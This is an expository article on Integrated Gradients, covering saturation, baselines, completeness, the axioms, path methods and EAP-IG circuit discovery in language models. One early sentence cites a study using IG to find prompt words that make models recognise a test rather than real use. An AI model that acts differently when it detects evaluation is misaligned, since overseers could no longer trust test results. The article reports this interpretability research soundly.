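# Integrated Gradients: attributing a neural network's output to its input features

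## What attribution is, and why the gradient alone fails

Integrated Gradients (IG) divides a neural network's output among the numbers that make up its input. When a network labels a photograph, IG gives each pixel a positive or negative share of the score for that label. When the input is a sentence, IG gives each word a share. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the method at Google in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). It requires no change to the network, only repeated calls to the gradient operation that deep-learning libraries provide.

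Researchers still use integrated gradients (IG). *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) applies it to two small Phi-3 language models to find which words in a prompt push a model towards classing the prompt as a test rather than real use. Opinions differ on how well IG works for such models. According to *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), IG has a good record in computer vision and molecular modelling but performs poorly on large language models.

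### The attribution question

Attribution treats a network as a function F that takes n numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and returns one number. Each input number is a feature. An image classifier that takes colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, since every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The classifier computes a score for each of perhaps a thousand kinds of object, and F is just one of those scores, usually the highest.

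A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Either the logit or the probability can serve as F, but they can behave differently, because lowering another class's logit raises the probability of "camera" even if the logit for "camera" stays the same. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses logits for this reason when generating pictures typical of a class. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan define F as a probability.

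Attribution measures how much each feature contributed to the network's score on a particular input. It gives a list of n numbers, one per feature. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) posed this problem for pixels in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, where a positive attribution is evidence for the class and a negative one is evidence against it. Because attribution concerns a single prediction, a feature that is useless on average can still be decisive in a particular case. Wrong predictions can be attributed too, so if a network mistakes a cricket for a mantis, the attributions measure how much each pixel contributed to the mantis score.

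### Reading a network like a linear model

The question is easy to answer when F is linear, that is, when F(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, because we can read the answer off the coefficients wᵢ. A deep network has no such coefficients, but it does have a gradient, the list of partial derivatives ∂F/∂xᵢ. Each is the rate at which the score changes as feature i changes and the other features stay fixed. The gradient of a linear model is its list of coefficients, while the gradient of a deep network at x gives the coefficients of the linear function that best matches F near x.

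*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) proposed using the gradient of the class probability to explain single decisions. Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to deep image classifiers. They reasoned that the pixels with the largest gradients need to change least to move the score most, and that these pixels should lie on the object.

Even in a linear model, a feature's coefficient alone doesn't give its contribution to the output, because the contribution also depends on the feature's value. For example, F(x) = 3x₁ + 0.5x₂ has a score of 8 at the input (1, 10). The gradient is (3, 0.5), which ranks the first feature far ahead, yet the second supplied 5 of the 8 points. Multiplying each feature by its gradient, a method called gradient times input, gives the correct contributions of 3 and 5, which add up to the score. *Evaluating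 Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) traces the method to work by Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas in 2014. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) described the result as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. The estimate is exact for a linear model.

Gradient times input remains common in research on the internals of language models, where it is called "attribution patching". *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out that IG reduces to gradient times input when computed in a single step.

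### Saturation

Both methods break down once F stops being linear, and it takes very little to break them. Most of the networks in this literature contain rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which compute ReLU(z) = max(z, 0): a positive number passes through unchanged and a negative one becomes zero. In their 2017 paper Sundararajan and colleagues gave an example with one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

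At x = 0, the ReLU's input is 1 and f is 0. As x increases to 1, the ReLU's input falls to 0 and f increases at the same rate as x. When x is greater than 1, the ReLU's input is negative, so the ReLU outputs 0 and f stays at 1.

| x | f(x) | Gradient at x | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the input is 2 and the point of comparison is 0. The output rises from 0 to 1 between them, and since x is the only feature, it must get credit for the whole increase. But the gradient at 2 is zero, so gradient times input is also zero.

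The derivative is correct, since small changes in x around 2 do not change the output. But attribution must account for how f came to be 1, and the slope that explains this lies between 0 and 1, where neither method evaluates the gradient. IG adds up the gradients along the path from 0 to 2, and so recovers the full rise of 1.

This flattening is called saturation. The gradient is near zero at the input even though the feature affected the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) shows that this can happen without a sharp corner, using a smooth function that amounts to f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Between x = 0 and x = 1 the output rises by about 0.993, but the gradient at x = 1 is only about 0.034, so gradient times input accounts for about a thirtieth of the change.

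Deleting features one at a time also fails under saturation. A feature's deletion effect is the change in output when that feature is set to its comparison value and the others stay the same. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives an example with two inputs. The network's output rises with the sum of the inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the sum at 1 and the output unchanged. Each input therefore has a deletion effect of zero and a gradient of zero, even though setting both to 0 reduces the output to 0.

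Gradient times input can also err in the other direction. In another example from the same paper, a ReLU subtracts 10 from its input x, so it outputs 0 until x passes 10. At x = 9.9, gradient times input gives x an attribution of 0. At x = 10.1, the attribution jumps to 10.1, although the output has risen only to 0.1. The constant −10 accounts for the difference.

### Saturation in trained networks

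Toy functions show that the gradient can fail, and *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016), an earlier paper by the inventors of IG, gives evidence that it fails in practice. The paper tested a GoogleNet image classifier on thirty random photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. It multiplied all the pixel values in each photograph by a factor α and tracked the probability of the top class as α rose from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original). The probability flattened for every photograph, and for most of them it did so by about α = 0.2. Softmax squashes large values, but this does not fully explain the flattening, because the logits and the activity of the intermediate layers flattened too.

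The size of the flat part of the range varies by network. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, only the stretch from α = 0.9 to 1 was flat. The plain gradient is still affected, because it is measured at α = 1.

Good networks saturate even though vanishing gradients are a well-known obstacle to training. Sundararajan and colleagues hypothesized that the gradients of important features vanish only after the network has learned those features well, when the input lies far from the decision boundary. If so, the gradient is least informative for a network's most confident predictions.

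One photograph in the 2016 paper shows the consequence. The network labelled it "reflex camera" with probability 0.9938, but most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out those regions to test whether the network relied on the background raised the probability slightly, to 0.9966, so the prediction had not depended on them. In the gradient of the blacked-out picture, most of the large values still fell outside the camera. This is one image, and blacking out part of a picture creates an unnatural input with problems of its own, but the paper reports that gradients often missed the relevant pixels in other images too.

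Text gave a similar result. An LSTM, an older recurrent type of language model, was given "the shareholders claimed more" and assigned a probability of 0.53 to the next word, "than". The obvious reason is the word "more", but its gradient score was −0.0009, which is tiny and has the wrong sign. IG attributed 0.66 to "more", 0.19 to "claimed", and negative amounts to the first two words. The four attributions add up to 0.53.

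The problem persists in newer architectures. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), a study of why language models overstate their confidence, uses a variant of IG to trace the internal connections responsible. It cites saturation as the reason for this choice, since a neuron can be fully active and critical to the output while its local gradient is close to zero.

### Why blame needs a baseline

In the one-ReLU example, there was a rise from 0 to 1 to explain only because we had a second input, x = 0, for comparison. Sundararajan and colleagues argue in the 2017 paper that people assign blame in general this way, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. For a network, the baseline is the input chosen to represent the absence of a cause. The usual baseline for an object recogniser is a black image, on which the score for any class is close to zero.

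How much x contributed depends on the baseline it is compared with. If the baseline in the example were 1.5 instead of 0, the output would be 1 at both the baseline and the input, and an attribution of zero to x would be correct. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that users ask themselves "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" They also observe that gradient times input already has a baseline of all zeros, whether or not the user intended it. The plain gradient has no baseline, which they count as a limitation, since it describes F at only one point.

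IG still gives zero if F is flat all the way from the baseline to the input. Zero is the right answer when dividing the difference between the two outputs among the features, because the two outputs are the same. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) treats this as a failure of the method, because a somewhat larger change to the same feature might switch on a ReLU and alter the output. That objection is fair if the goal is to find out what could change the score.

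### The methods that existed in 2017

Several attribution methods competed with IG when it appeared, and most of them send a signal backwards through the network from the output to the input. The simplest is the saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues, an image showing the size of the gradient at each pixel. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which alters the backward pass so that each ReLU discards the signal if the ReLU was off or the signal is negative. The resulting images are much cleaner, but features that count against a class can vanish from them. A ReLU that is off also still blocks the signal, so the one-ReLU example again gets an attribution of zero.

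Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), from Bach and colleagues, starts with the score and redistributes it backward layer by layer, keeping the total constant, until all of it is assigned to the pixels. The literature disagrees on whether LRP escapes saturation. The 2017 IG paper says it does. But Shrikumar and colleagues had shown a year earlier that in networks made of ReLUs and other piecewise-linear parts, LRP's basic rule gives the same result as gradient times input, provided the constant terms are included. The basic rule would then also give zero on the example. Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints that more than one algorithm can satisfy, so the two papers may be describing different versions.

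DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues proposed in 2016 and revised in 2017, compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input (their term for the baseline) and passes these differences back in place of gradients. On the one-ReLU example with a reference of 0, it gives x the correct attribution of 1. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan objected, however, that DeepLIFT can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function.

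Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan wanted a method that relied only on true gradients, like a saliency map, and used a baseline, like DeepLIFT. Their November 2016 paper introduced the term "integrated gradients" for one of two ways to summarise the gradients of a progressively dimmed input, which was to add them up. The other was to view them one at a time or as an animation. By 2017 they had adopted the sum as their method. Economists had been using the same integral to divide the cost of joint projects since Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley's work of 1974.

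## The integral and how it divides up the output

IG replaces the single gradient at the input with an average of the gradients along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. The attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The number α measures progress along the line. At α = 0 the point x′ + α(x − x′) is the baseline, at α = 1 it is the input, and at α = 0.5 every feature is halfway between its baseline and input values. When the input is a photograph and the baseline is black, the points in between are dimmed copies of the photograph, as in the 2016 experiment.

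The partial derivative is the slope of the output with respect to feature i at one of these points. Because α covers an interval of length 1, integrating the slopes gives their average. The factor in front, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, is how much the feature changes from the baseline to the input. An attribution is therefore a change multiplied by an average slope, so it has the same units as the output. A feature with the same value in the baseline and the input gets an attribution of zero, however steep its slope.

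Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) point out in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* that the notation uses xᵢ in two senses. It is the feature's fixed final value in front of the integral, and the value that changes with α in the derivative.

For the one-ReLU function above, the average slope between the baseline of 0 and the input of 2 is 0.5. Multiplying this slope by the change in x, which is 2, gives the attribution of 1.

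### Why the attributions add up

The attributions always sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. To prove it, let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at each point of the line, so that g(0) is the output at the baseline and g(1) is the output at the input. As α increases, each feature changes at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ. By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

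We now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). On the right, each constant xᵢ − x′ᵢ moves outside its integral, so the i-th term is IGᵢ and the right side is the sum of the attributions.

Sundararajan and colleagues state this for functions that are continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere, which covers networks built from ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling. When the line crosses a kink, the gradient is undefined at only one point, which doesn't affect the integral. But if the line runs along a kink, the gradient can be undefined throughout. This happens for min(x₁, x₂) between (0, 0) and (1, 1), because the two features are equal at every point of the line. Which feature gets the credit then depends on how the software handles ties.

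### A logistic example

The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Take F = σ(4x₁ + 2x₂ − 3), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Both features equal α along the line, so the number inside σ rises from −3 to 3.

| α | F | Gradient for x₁ | Gradient for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.047 | 0.181 | 0.090 |
| 0.25 | 0.182 | 0.597 | 0.298 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
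| 0.75 | 0.818 | 0.597 | 0.298 |
| 1 | 0.953 | 0.181 | 0.090 |

The gradients average 0.603 and 0.302 over the whole line. Each feature changed by 1, so these averages are also the attributions, and they add up to the output's rise of 0.905. Gradient times input uses only the last row, where the output has already saturated, so it gives 0.181 and 0.090, which together make up about 30% of the rise.

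IG gives x₁ twice as much as x₂, matching the weights of 4 and 2. This holds for every logistic model. The gradient for feature i is its weight wᵢ times the slope of σ, and at any given point the slope of σ is the same for all features. Averaging along the line therefore multiplies every wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) by the same number, and completeness determines that number:

IGᵢ = [wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) / Σⱼ wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)] × (F(x) − F(x′))

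*Robust Attribution Regularization* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) uses this formula in a proof about one-layer networks. The formula doesn't depend on the shape of σ, so it applies to any smooth function of a single weighted sum, except when the weighted changes sum to zero and make the denominator zero. In that case the output is constant along the line, and the attributions also sum to zero.

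In the logistic example, gradient times input gave the right proportions but the wrong total. A deep network contains many units whose outputs flatten at different points, so the proportions can also be wrong. Consider F = min(5x₁, 1) + 0.5x₂ with the same baseline and input. The first feature raises the output by 1 and the second by 0.5, and IG gives exactly these amounts. Gradient times input gives 0 and 0.5, so it ranks the less important feature first.

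### Negative attributions

An attribution is negative when changing the feature from its baseline value to its actual value lowers the output, on balance, along the line. If F = σ(4x₁ − 2x₂ − 1), the output rises from 0.269 at (0, 0) to 0.731 at (1, 1), an increase of 0.462. The formula above gives x₁ an attribution of 0.924 and x₂ an attribution of −0.462. The attribution to x₁ is twice the total increase because it also offsets the negative attribution to x₂. Attributions are therefore not ordinary percentages of the change in output, since a single one can exceed the whole change.

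Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy from photographs of the retina. The large attributions fell on a few pixels that appeared to be lesions. They were positive around the edge of a lesion and negative inside it, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the network focuses on the lesion's boundary. With a black baseline, the negative values mean that brightening the interior pixels to their actual level reduced the score, not that the network classified the interior as healthy tissue.

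### Accounting for groups of features

The attributions add up to the change in output, so however the features are divided into groups, the group subtotals add up to it too. In an image, adding the attributions of a pixel's three colour values gives one number for the pixel, and adding those of an object's pixels gives one number for the object.

The 2017 paper applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts whether molecules are active against a target. The input described each atom by its type and each pair of atoms by the kind of bond between them or, if they had no bond, by their distance in the molecular graph. The baseline set all these features to zero. For one active molecule, the bonded pairs contributed 46% of the prediction score and the other pairs together contributed −3%. If the score at the baseline was negligible, completeness implies that the features of the atoms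 themselves contributed about 57%.

A subtotal near zero, such as the −3%, can mean either that every member of the group mattered little or that large positive and negative contributions cancelled. Chen and colleagues faced the same ambiguity when they trained image classifiers to have stable attributions. They penalised a network according to the size of the attributions for the change in its loss, or error, between an image and a slightly altered copy. If "size" means the plain sum, then by completeness the penalty equals the change in loss, and the method becomes ordinary adversarial training. This protects the predictions, but individual attributions can still change widely as long as they cancel, so Chen and colleagues also used the sum of their absolute values.

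Completeness also does not determine how to divide the total among the features. A method that attributed the entire 0.905 in the logistic example to x₁ would still satisfy it.

Individual attributions can be informative even without the totals. In a second chemistry network, W1N2, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that several atoms in a molecule had identical attributions despite being bonded to different atoms, a difference a chemist would expect to matter. They found the cause by inspecting the architecture, which did not fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs of atoms. As a result, any two atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond contributed identically, whatever they were bonded to.

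### The same integral at a hidden layer

The formula can also divide the output among the neurons of a hidden layer. Suppose the early layers compute activations h(x) and the later layers turn them into the output. As the input moves along its straight line, the activations move too, from h(x′) to h(x), though usually along a curve. Chen and colleagues prove a lemma that gives hidden neuron k the attribution

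∫₀¹ (∂F/∂hₖ) × (dhₖ/dα) dα

A hidden neuron's attribution is the gradient of the output with respect to the neuron, multiplied by the rate at which the neuron's activation changes and added up along the curve. The proof of completeness still works with hidden neurons in place of features, so the attributions in any one hidden layer also sum to F(x) − F(x′).

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, had derived the same quantity differently and named it conductance. They split each feature's IG attribution according to the hidden neurons it flows through, then added up the flow through each neuron. This method requires a sum over all the input features, and it scaled so poorly that they limited one experiment to 100 images. Later in 2018, Shrikumar and colleagues proved that the sum simplifies to the integral above, which standard gradient operations can compute.

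Including the neuron's rate of change in the integral can change the sign of its attribution. Suppose a hidden neuron computes h = −x and the output equals h. When x goes from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −1, and conductance assigns −1 to the neuron. Internal influence, an earlier measure, assigns +1 because it averages the output's gradient with respect to h but leaves out the change in h.

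Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an image classifier with 5,484 filters, which are groups of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of an image. Across 100 images, removing filters in order of conductance changed the predicted label after 3.7 filters on average, and only 3 images needed more than 10. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the label for only 5 images. When they removed filters one at a time, conductance correlated at 0.79 with the drop in score, while gradient times activation correlated at 0.92. They had warned that this test favours gradient times activation, because removing a single filter is much like taking a gradient.

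Shrikumar and colleagues found no advantage for the integral in a test on a network that classifies handwritten digits. They reset a tenth of a layer's neurons to their baseline activations and compared the change in the output with the total attribution of those neurons. The average error was about 458 for the integral, 457 for the plain gradient multiplied by the change in activation, and 422 for DeepLIFT. The researchers measured the output before softmax to avoid saturation, which removed the main reason to prefer the integral. Completeness doesn't help in this test either, because it guarantees the total only for the whole layer.

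### Finding circuits in language models

Most current work with IG on hidden units is about circuits. A language model consists of attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, which process each word's position separately. Researchers treat these components as nodes in a graph, with an edge wherever one component's output feeds into another. A circuit is a small part of the graph that does a task, such as choosing "are" rather than "is" after "The keys on the cabinet".

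Activation patching measures an edge's importance directly. It runs the model on the original prompt with one edge's signal replaced by its signal from a corrupted prompt, such as "The key on the cabinet", and records how the output changes. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and each needs its own run. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each edge's signal by the gradient at the original prompt. This is gradient times input with the corrupted prompt as the baseline, and it fails under saturation in the same way.

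Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, replaced that gradient with an average over five blends of the two prompts, and called the result EAP-IG. Words can't be blended, so the method blends their embeddings, the vectors of numbers that represent them inside the model. The score for an edge from component u to component v is

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) × average of ∂L/∂(input of v)

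where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on the original and corrupted prompts, and L is a loss that increases as the model gets worse at the task.

EAP-IG is close to conductance, but it multiplies the total change in a signal by the average gradient, while conductance multiplies the change at each step by the gradient at that step and then adds up the products. Suppose a network computes h = x² and then F = h², and x goes from 0 to 1. The output rises by 1, and conductance attributes all of it to h. The average gradient with respect to h is 2/3 and h changes by 1, so EAP-IG attributes only 2/3 to h. Moving the activations themselves in a straight line restores completeness, but it takes a separate set of runs for each layer. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit that includes EAP-IG among its stable algorithms, describes this version.

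Hanna and colleagues tested each circuit by replacing the signals on every edge outside it with those from the corrupted prompt, then checking whether GPT-2 small could still do the task. Circuits that pass are called faithful. With the task's own score as the loss, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks. The gap was widest for subject–verb agreement, where EAP found no faithful circuit until it could use 1,000 edges. On a task that requires naming the right person in a sentence, circuits from both methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits from activation patching passed 80%. EAP-IG did not consistently estimate the patching effects more accurately than EAP. Its advantage seems to come from ranking the few most important edges better.

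Larger models give a more mixed picture. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a benchmark that tests circuits of many sizes. Its CMD score is the average gap between a circuit's behaviour and the full model's, so lower is better. These are five of the eleven combinations of task and model:

| Task and model | Random edges | EAP | EAP-IG, blended prompts | EAP-IG, blended activations |
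|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the right person, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Naming the right person, Gemma-2 2B | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Easy science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

EAP-IG with blended prompts had the best average of all the methods tested. But on the three question-answering tasks for Llama, the largest model, plain EAP did as well or better.

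Several newer methods build on EAP-IG. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report gains from averaging EAP-IG's scores with those of other methods, and from discarding edges whose scores change sign when the data are resampled. *MINAR* (2026) adapts EAP-IG to networks that process graphs, and *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) uses it to find which circuit to modify when changing a fact a model has learned.

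EAP-IG also has competitors. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces the gradients with a modified backward pass called RelP, which had the best CMD score on three of five Llama tasks and the second best on the other two. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), methods that search for circuits by optimisation usually find sparser circuits than attribution does. In *Beyond Patching* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues object to the dependence on corrupted prompts, since choosing a different one can change the circuit. Their method instead looks for gradient patterns shared across paraphrases of a prompt. It matched or outperformed the EAP family on twelve tasks, though only in two small models.

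The circuits that EAP-IG finds are unstable. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) ran EAP-IG on repeated resamples of the same data. On average, two circuits shared 56% of the edges that appeared in either one, well below the 80% that the paper tentatively suggests as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. The exact effects of patching an edge also varied considerably from prompt to prompt, so IG is not the only cause of the instability.

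The tests used to rank these methods also have a weakness. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits found by EAP, EAP-IG and two other methods. In 13% to 24% of the pairs, depending on the method, the standard faithfulness score favoured the circuit that was worse at reproducing the model's answers on new prompts. This happens partly because replacing the signals outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it. When Geng and colleagues restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, the score switched to favouring the better circuit in 96 of them.

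## The axioms and the claim of uniqueness

Sundararajan and colleagues designed IG to satisfy axioms, which are properties they believed every attribution method ought to have. They took this approach because none of the tests they could think of separated an attribution method's errors from other problems. Suppose someone deletes the pixels with the largest attributions and the score barely moves. The attribution method may be at fault, but the network may also be misbehaving, or the deletion may have produced a picture unlike anything in the training data.

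### Six axioms

| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If the input and baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero attribution | In the one-ReLU function, x gets some credit when it goes from 0 to 2 |
| Sensitivity (b) | A feature that never affects the output gets zero | For F = x₁², the feature x₂ gets 0 |
| Implementation Invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions | A network that computes 2x and one that computes x + x give x the same credit |
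| Linearity | The attributions for aF + bG are a times those for F plus b times those for G | A feature that gets 0.4 in one network and 0.2 in another gets 0.3 in their average |
| Completeness | The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′) | In the logistic example, the two attributions add up to 0.905 |
| Symmetry-Preserving | If swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions | For σ(x₁ + x₂), with both features going from 0 to 1, each gets half |

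IG satisfies all six axioms. Sensitivity (a) holds because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ gives every unchanged feature zero, so by Completeness the one feature that changed gets the whole difference in output. Implementation Invariance holds because a gradient depends only on the function, and Linearity holds because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives.

The earlier methods each break at least one axiom. The plain gradient and gradient times input break Sensitivity (a), as the one-ReLU example showed. LIME, a method from 2016 that fits a simple model to the network's outputs near the input, satisfies Implementation Invariance but can also break Sensitivity (a), because all the points it samples may lie in a flat region. DeepLIFT and LRP avoid this problem by taking one large step from a baseline, but Sundararajan and colleagues argue that they break Implementation Invariance.

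The deletion effect satisfies Implementation Invariance, linearity and both sensitivity axioms. But it violates completeness, because in the saturating network with two inputs, both deletion effects were zero although the output had risen by 1.

### Two networks that compute the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate the failure of Implementation Invariance with two small networks:

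f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks f and g differ only in where they subtract the 1. If x₁ is at least 1, ReLU(x₁) − 1 and ReLU(x₁ − 1) are the same, so f and g are equal. If x₁ is less than 1, the input to the outer ReLU is zero or negative in both networks, so both output 0.

The output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (3, 1). Along the straight line between them, the features are 3α and α, so the output is ReLU(2α − 1), which stays at 0 until α = 0.5. The gradient is (0, 0) on the first half of the line and (1, −1) on the second half. IG therefore gives x₁ an attribution of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and x₂ an attribution of −1 × 0.5 = −0.5. The calculation depends only on the function, so the result is the same for both networks.

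DeepLIFT replaces each ReLU's slope with a ratio, the change in the ReLU's output between baseline and input divided by the change in its input. In f, the outer ReLU's input goes from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, a ratio of 1/2. The inner ReLUs have ratios of 1. The attributions are then 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 for x₁ and −1 × 1/2 = −0.5 for x₂, the same as IG's. In g, the input to the ReLU around x₁ − 1 goes from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, a ratio of 2/3. The other two ReLUs have ratios of 1, so x₁ gets 3 × 2/3 = 2 and x₂ gets −1.

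| Method | Attributions in f | Attributions in g |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |

Sundararajan and colleagues say that LRP also gives different attributions for the two networks, but its basic rule, which matches gradient times input in ReLU networks, gives 3 and −1 for both.

This happens because the chain rule can fail for finite changes when a unit combines several inputs. For derivatives, the rule ensures that working backwards through the layers gives the same gradient however the network arranges its computation. Sundararajan and colleagues write the failure as an inequality for a single chain of functions, but there the intermediate changes cancel and the rule holds. With several inputs, the ratios are not unique. Any pair m₁ and m₂ with 3m₁ + m₂ = 1 accounts for the whole change in output, and there are infinitely many such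 pairs. DeepLIFT gets 1/2 and −1/2 from the layout of f, and 2/3 and −1 from the layout of g.

This matters in practice because networks usually have more parameters than they need. Training from different starting points could produce either f or g, and a user who cares only about the function would see the explanation change even though the function had not. Someone studying the internal mechanism might want to tell f and g apart, but that is a question about hidden neurons rather than input features.

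The network f also exposes a flaw in guided backpropagation. When x₁ is 3, raising x₂ from 0 to 2 steadily lowers the output from 2 to 0, yet guided backpropagation gives x₂ an attribution of zero because it discards the negative signal that reaches x₂'s ReLU. Deconvolutional networks, an older method with a similar rule, fail in the same way.

### Path methods and cost sharing

To argue that IG is the only method with the right properties, Sundararajan and colleagues turned to economics. In a cost-sharing problem, each participant in a joint project has a demand xᵢ, and F(x) is the cost of meeting all the demands. Aumann and Shapley's rule for dividing this cost is the same as IG with a baseline of zero. It increases all demands in proportion from zero to their final levels, and charges each participant for the extra cost that the growth in their own demand causes along the way.

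Demands could also grow in some other order. A path method attributes the output along any chosen path γ(t) that starts at the baseline when t = 0 and reaches the input when t = 1:

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(t))/∂xᵢ × γᵢ′(t) dt

Here γᵢ(t) is the value of feature i at time t, and γᵢ′(t) is the rate at which it changes. For the straight line this rate is always xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which gives the IG formula.

The choice of path can greatly change the attributions. For F = x₁x₂, with both features going from 0 to 1, the straight line gives each feature 1/2. If x₁ reaches 1 before x₂ moves, x₁ gets 0, because the product stays at zero while x₁ rises, and x₂ gets 1. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, describe this example geometrically. If we draw the path in a unit square with x₁ on the horizontal axis and x₂ on the vertical axis, the attribution to x₁ is the area under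 the path and the attribution to x₂ is the area above it. The two areas add to 1, as completeness requires.

Sundararajan and colleagues argue for uniqueness in two steps in their 2017 paper. They first use a 2004 theorem by the economist Eric Friedman, which they take to mean that only path methods satisfy Implementation Invariance, Sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness. They then add their own theorem that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

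Friedman's theorem covers weighted averages of path methods as well as single paths, because averaging methods that satisfy these axioms produces another method that satisfies them. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that some averages also preserve symmetry, so they claim that IG is unique among methods that use a single path.

### Testing the symmetry proof

The proof of the second step is by contradiction. Suppose a path from all zeros to all ones is not the straight line. Then at some point two features must have different values, say xᵢ > xⱼ. The two start equal and finish equal, so some stretch of the path begins with both at a value a, ends with both at a value b, and has xᵢ > xⱼ everywhere in between.

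Sundararajan and colleagues then choose a function that treats the two features alike and changes only on this stretch, where it equals (xᵢ − a)(xⱼ − a). This is the product example again, in a smaller square. Since xᵢ is ahead of xⱼ, the path runs below the diagonal, so less than half of the square lies under it. xᵢ therefore receives a smaller attribution than xⱼ even though the features are symmetric, so the path fails the axiom.

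The idea is sound, but the function in the 2017 proof is not well defined. It equals 0 wherever the smaller feature is at most a, and (b − a)² wherever the larger feature is at least b, and both conditions can hold at once. The proof also omits the rates of change γᵢ′ and γⱼ′ from the integrals, though the argument from areas makes up for this. Lerma and Lucas replace the function with the product g(xᵢ)g(xⱼ), where g rises from 0 to b − a as its input goes from a to b and is constant elsewhere. They also require the path to be strictly monotone, meaning that each feature always moves in one direction.

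A larger gap is that the proof only covers a path from all zeros to all ones. The symmetry axiom imposes no condition on two features whose values differ in the input or the baseline, and real inputs almost always have such features. Lerma and Lucas use this gap to construct a rule that adds a curve to the straight line. The curve vanishes when the two features have equal values in both the input and the baseline, so the rule satisfies the axiom, but for other inputs the path bends.

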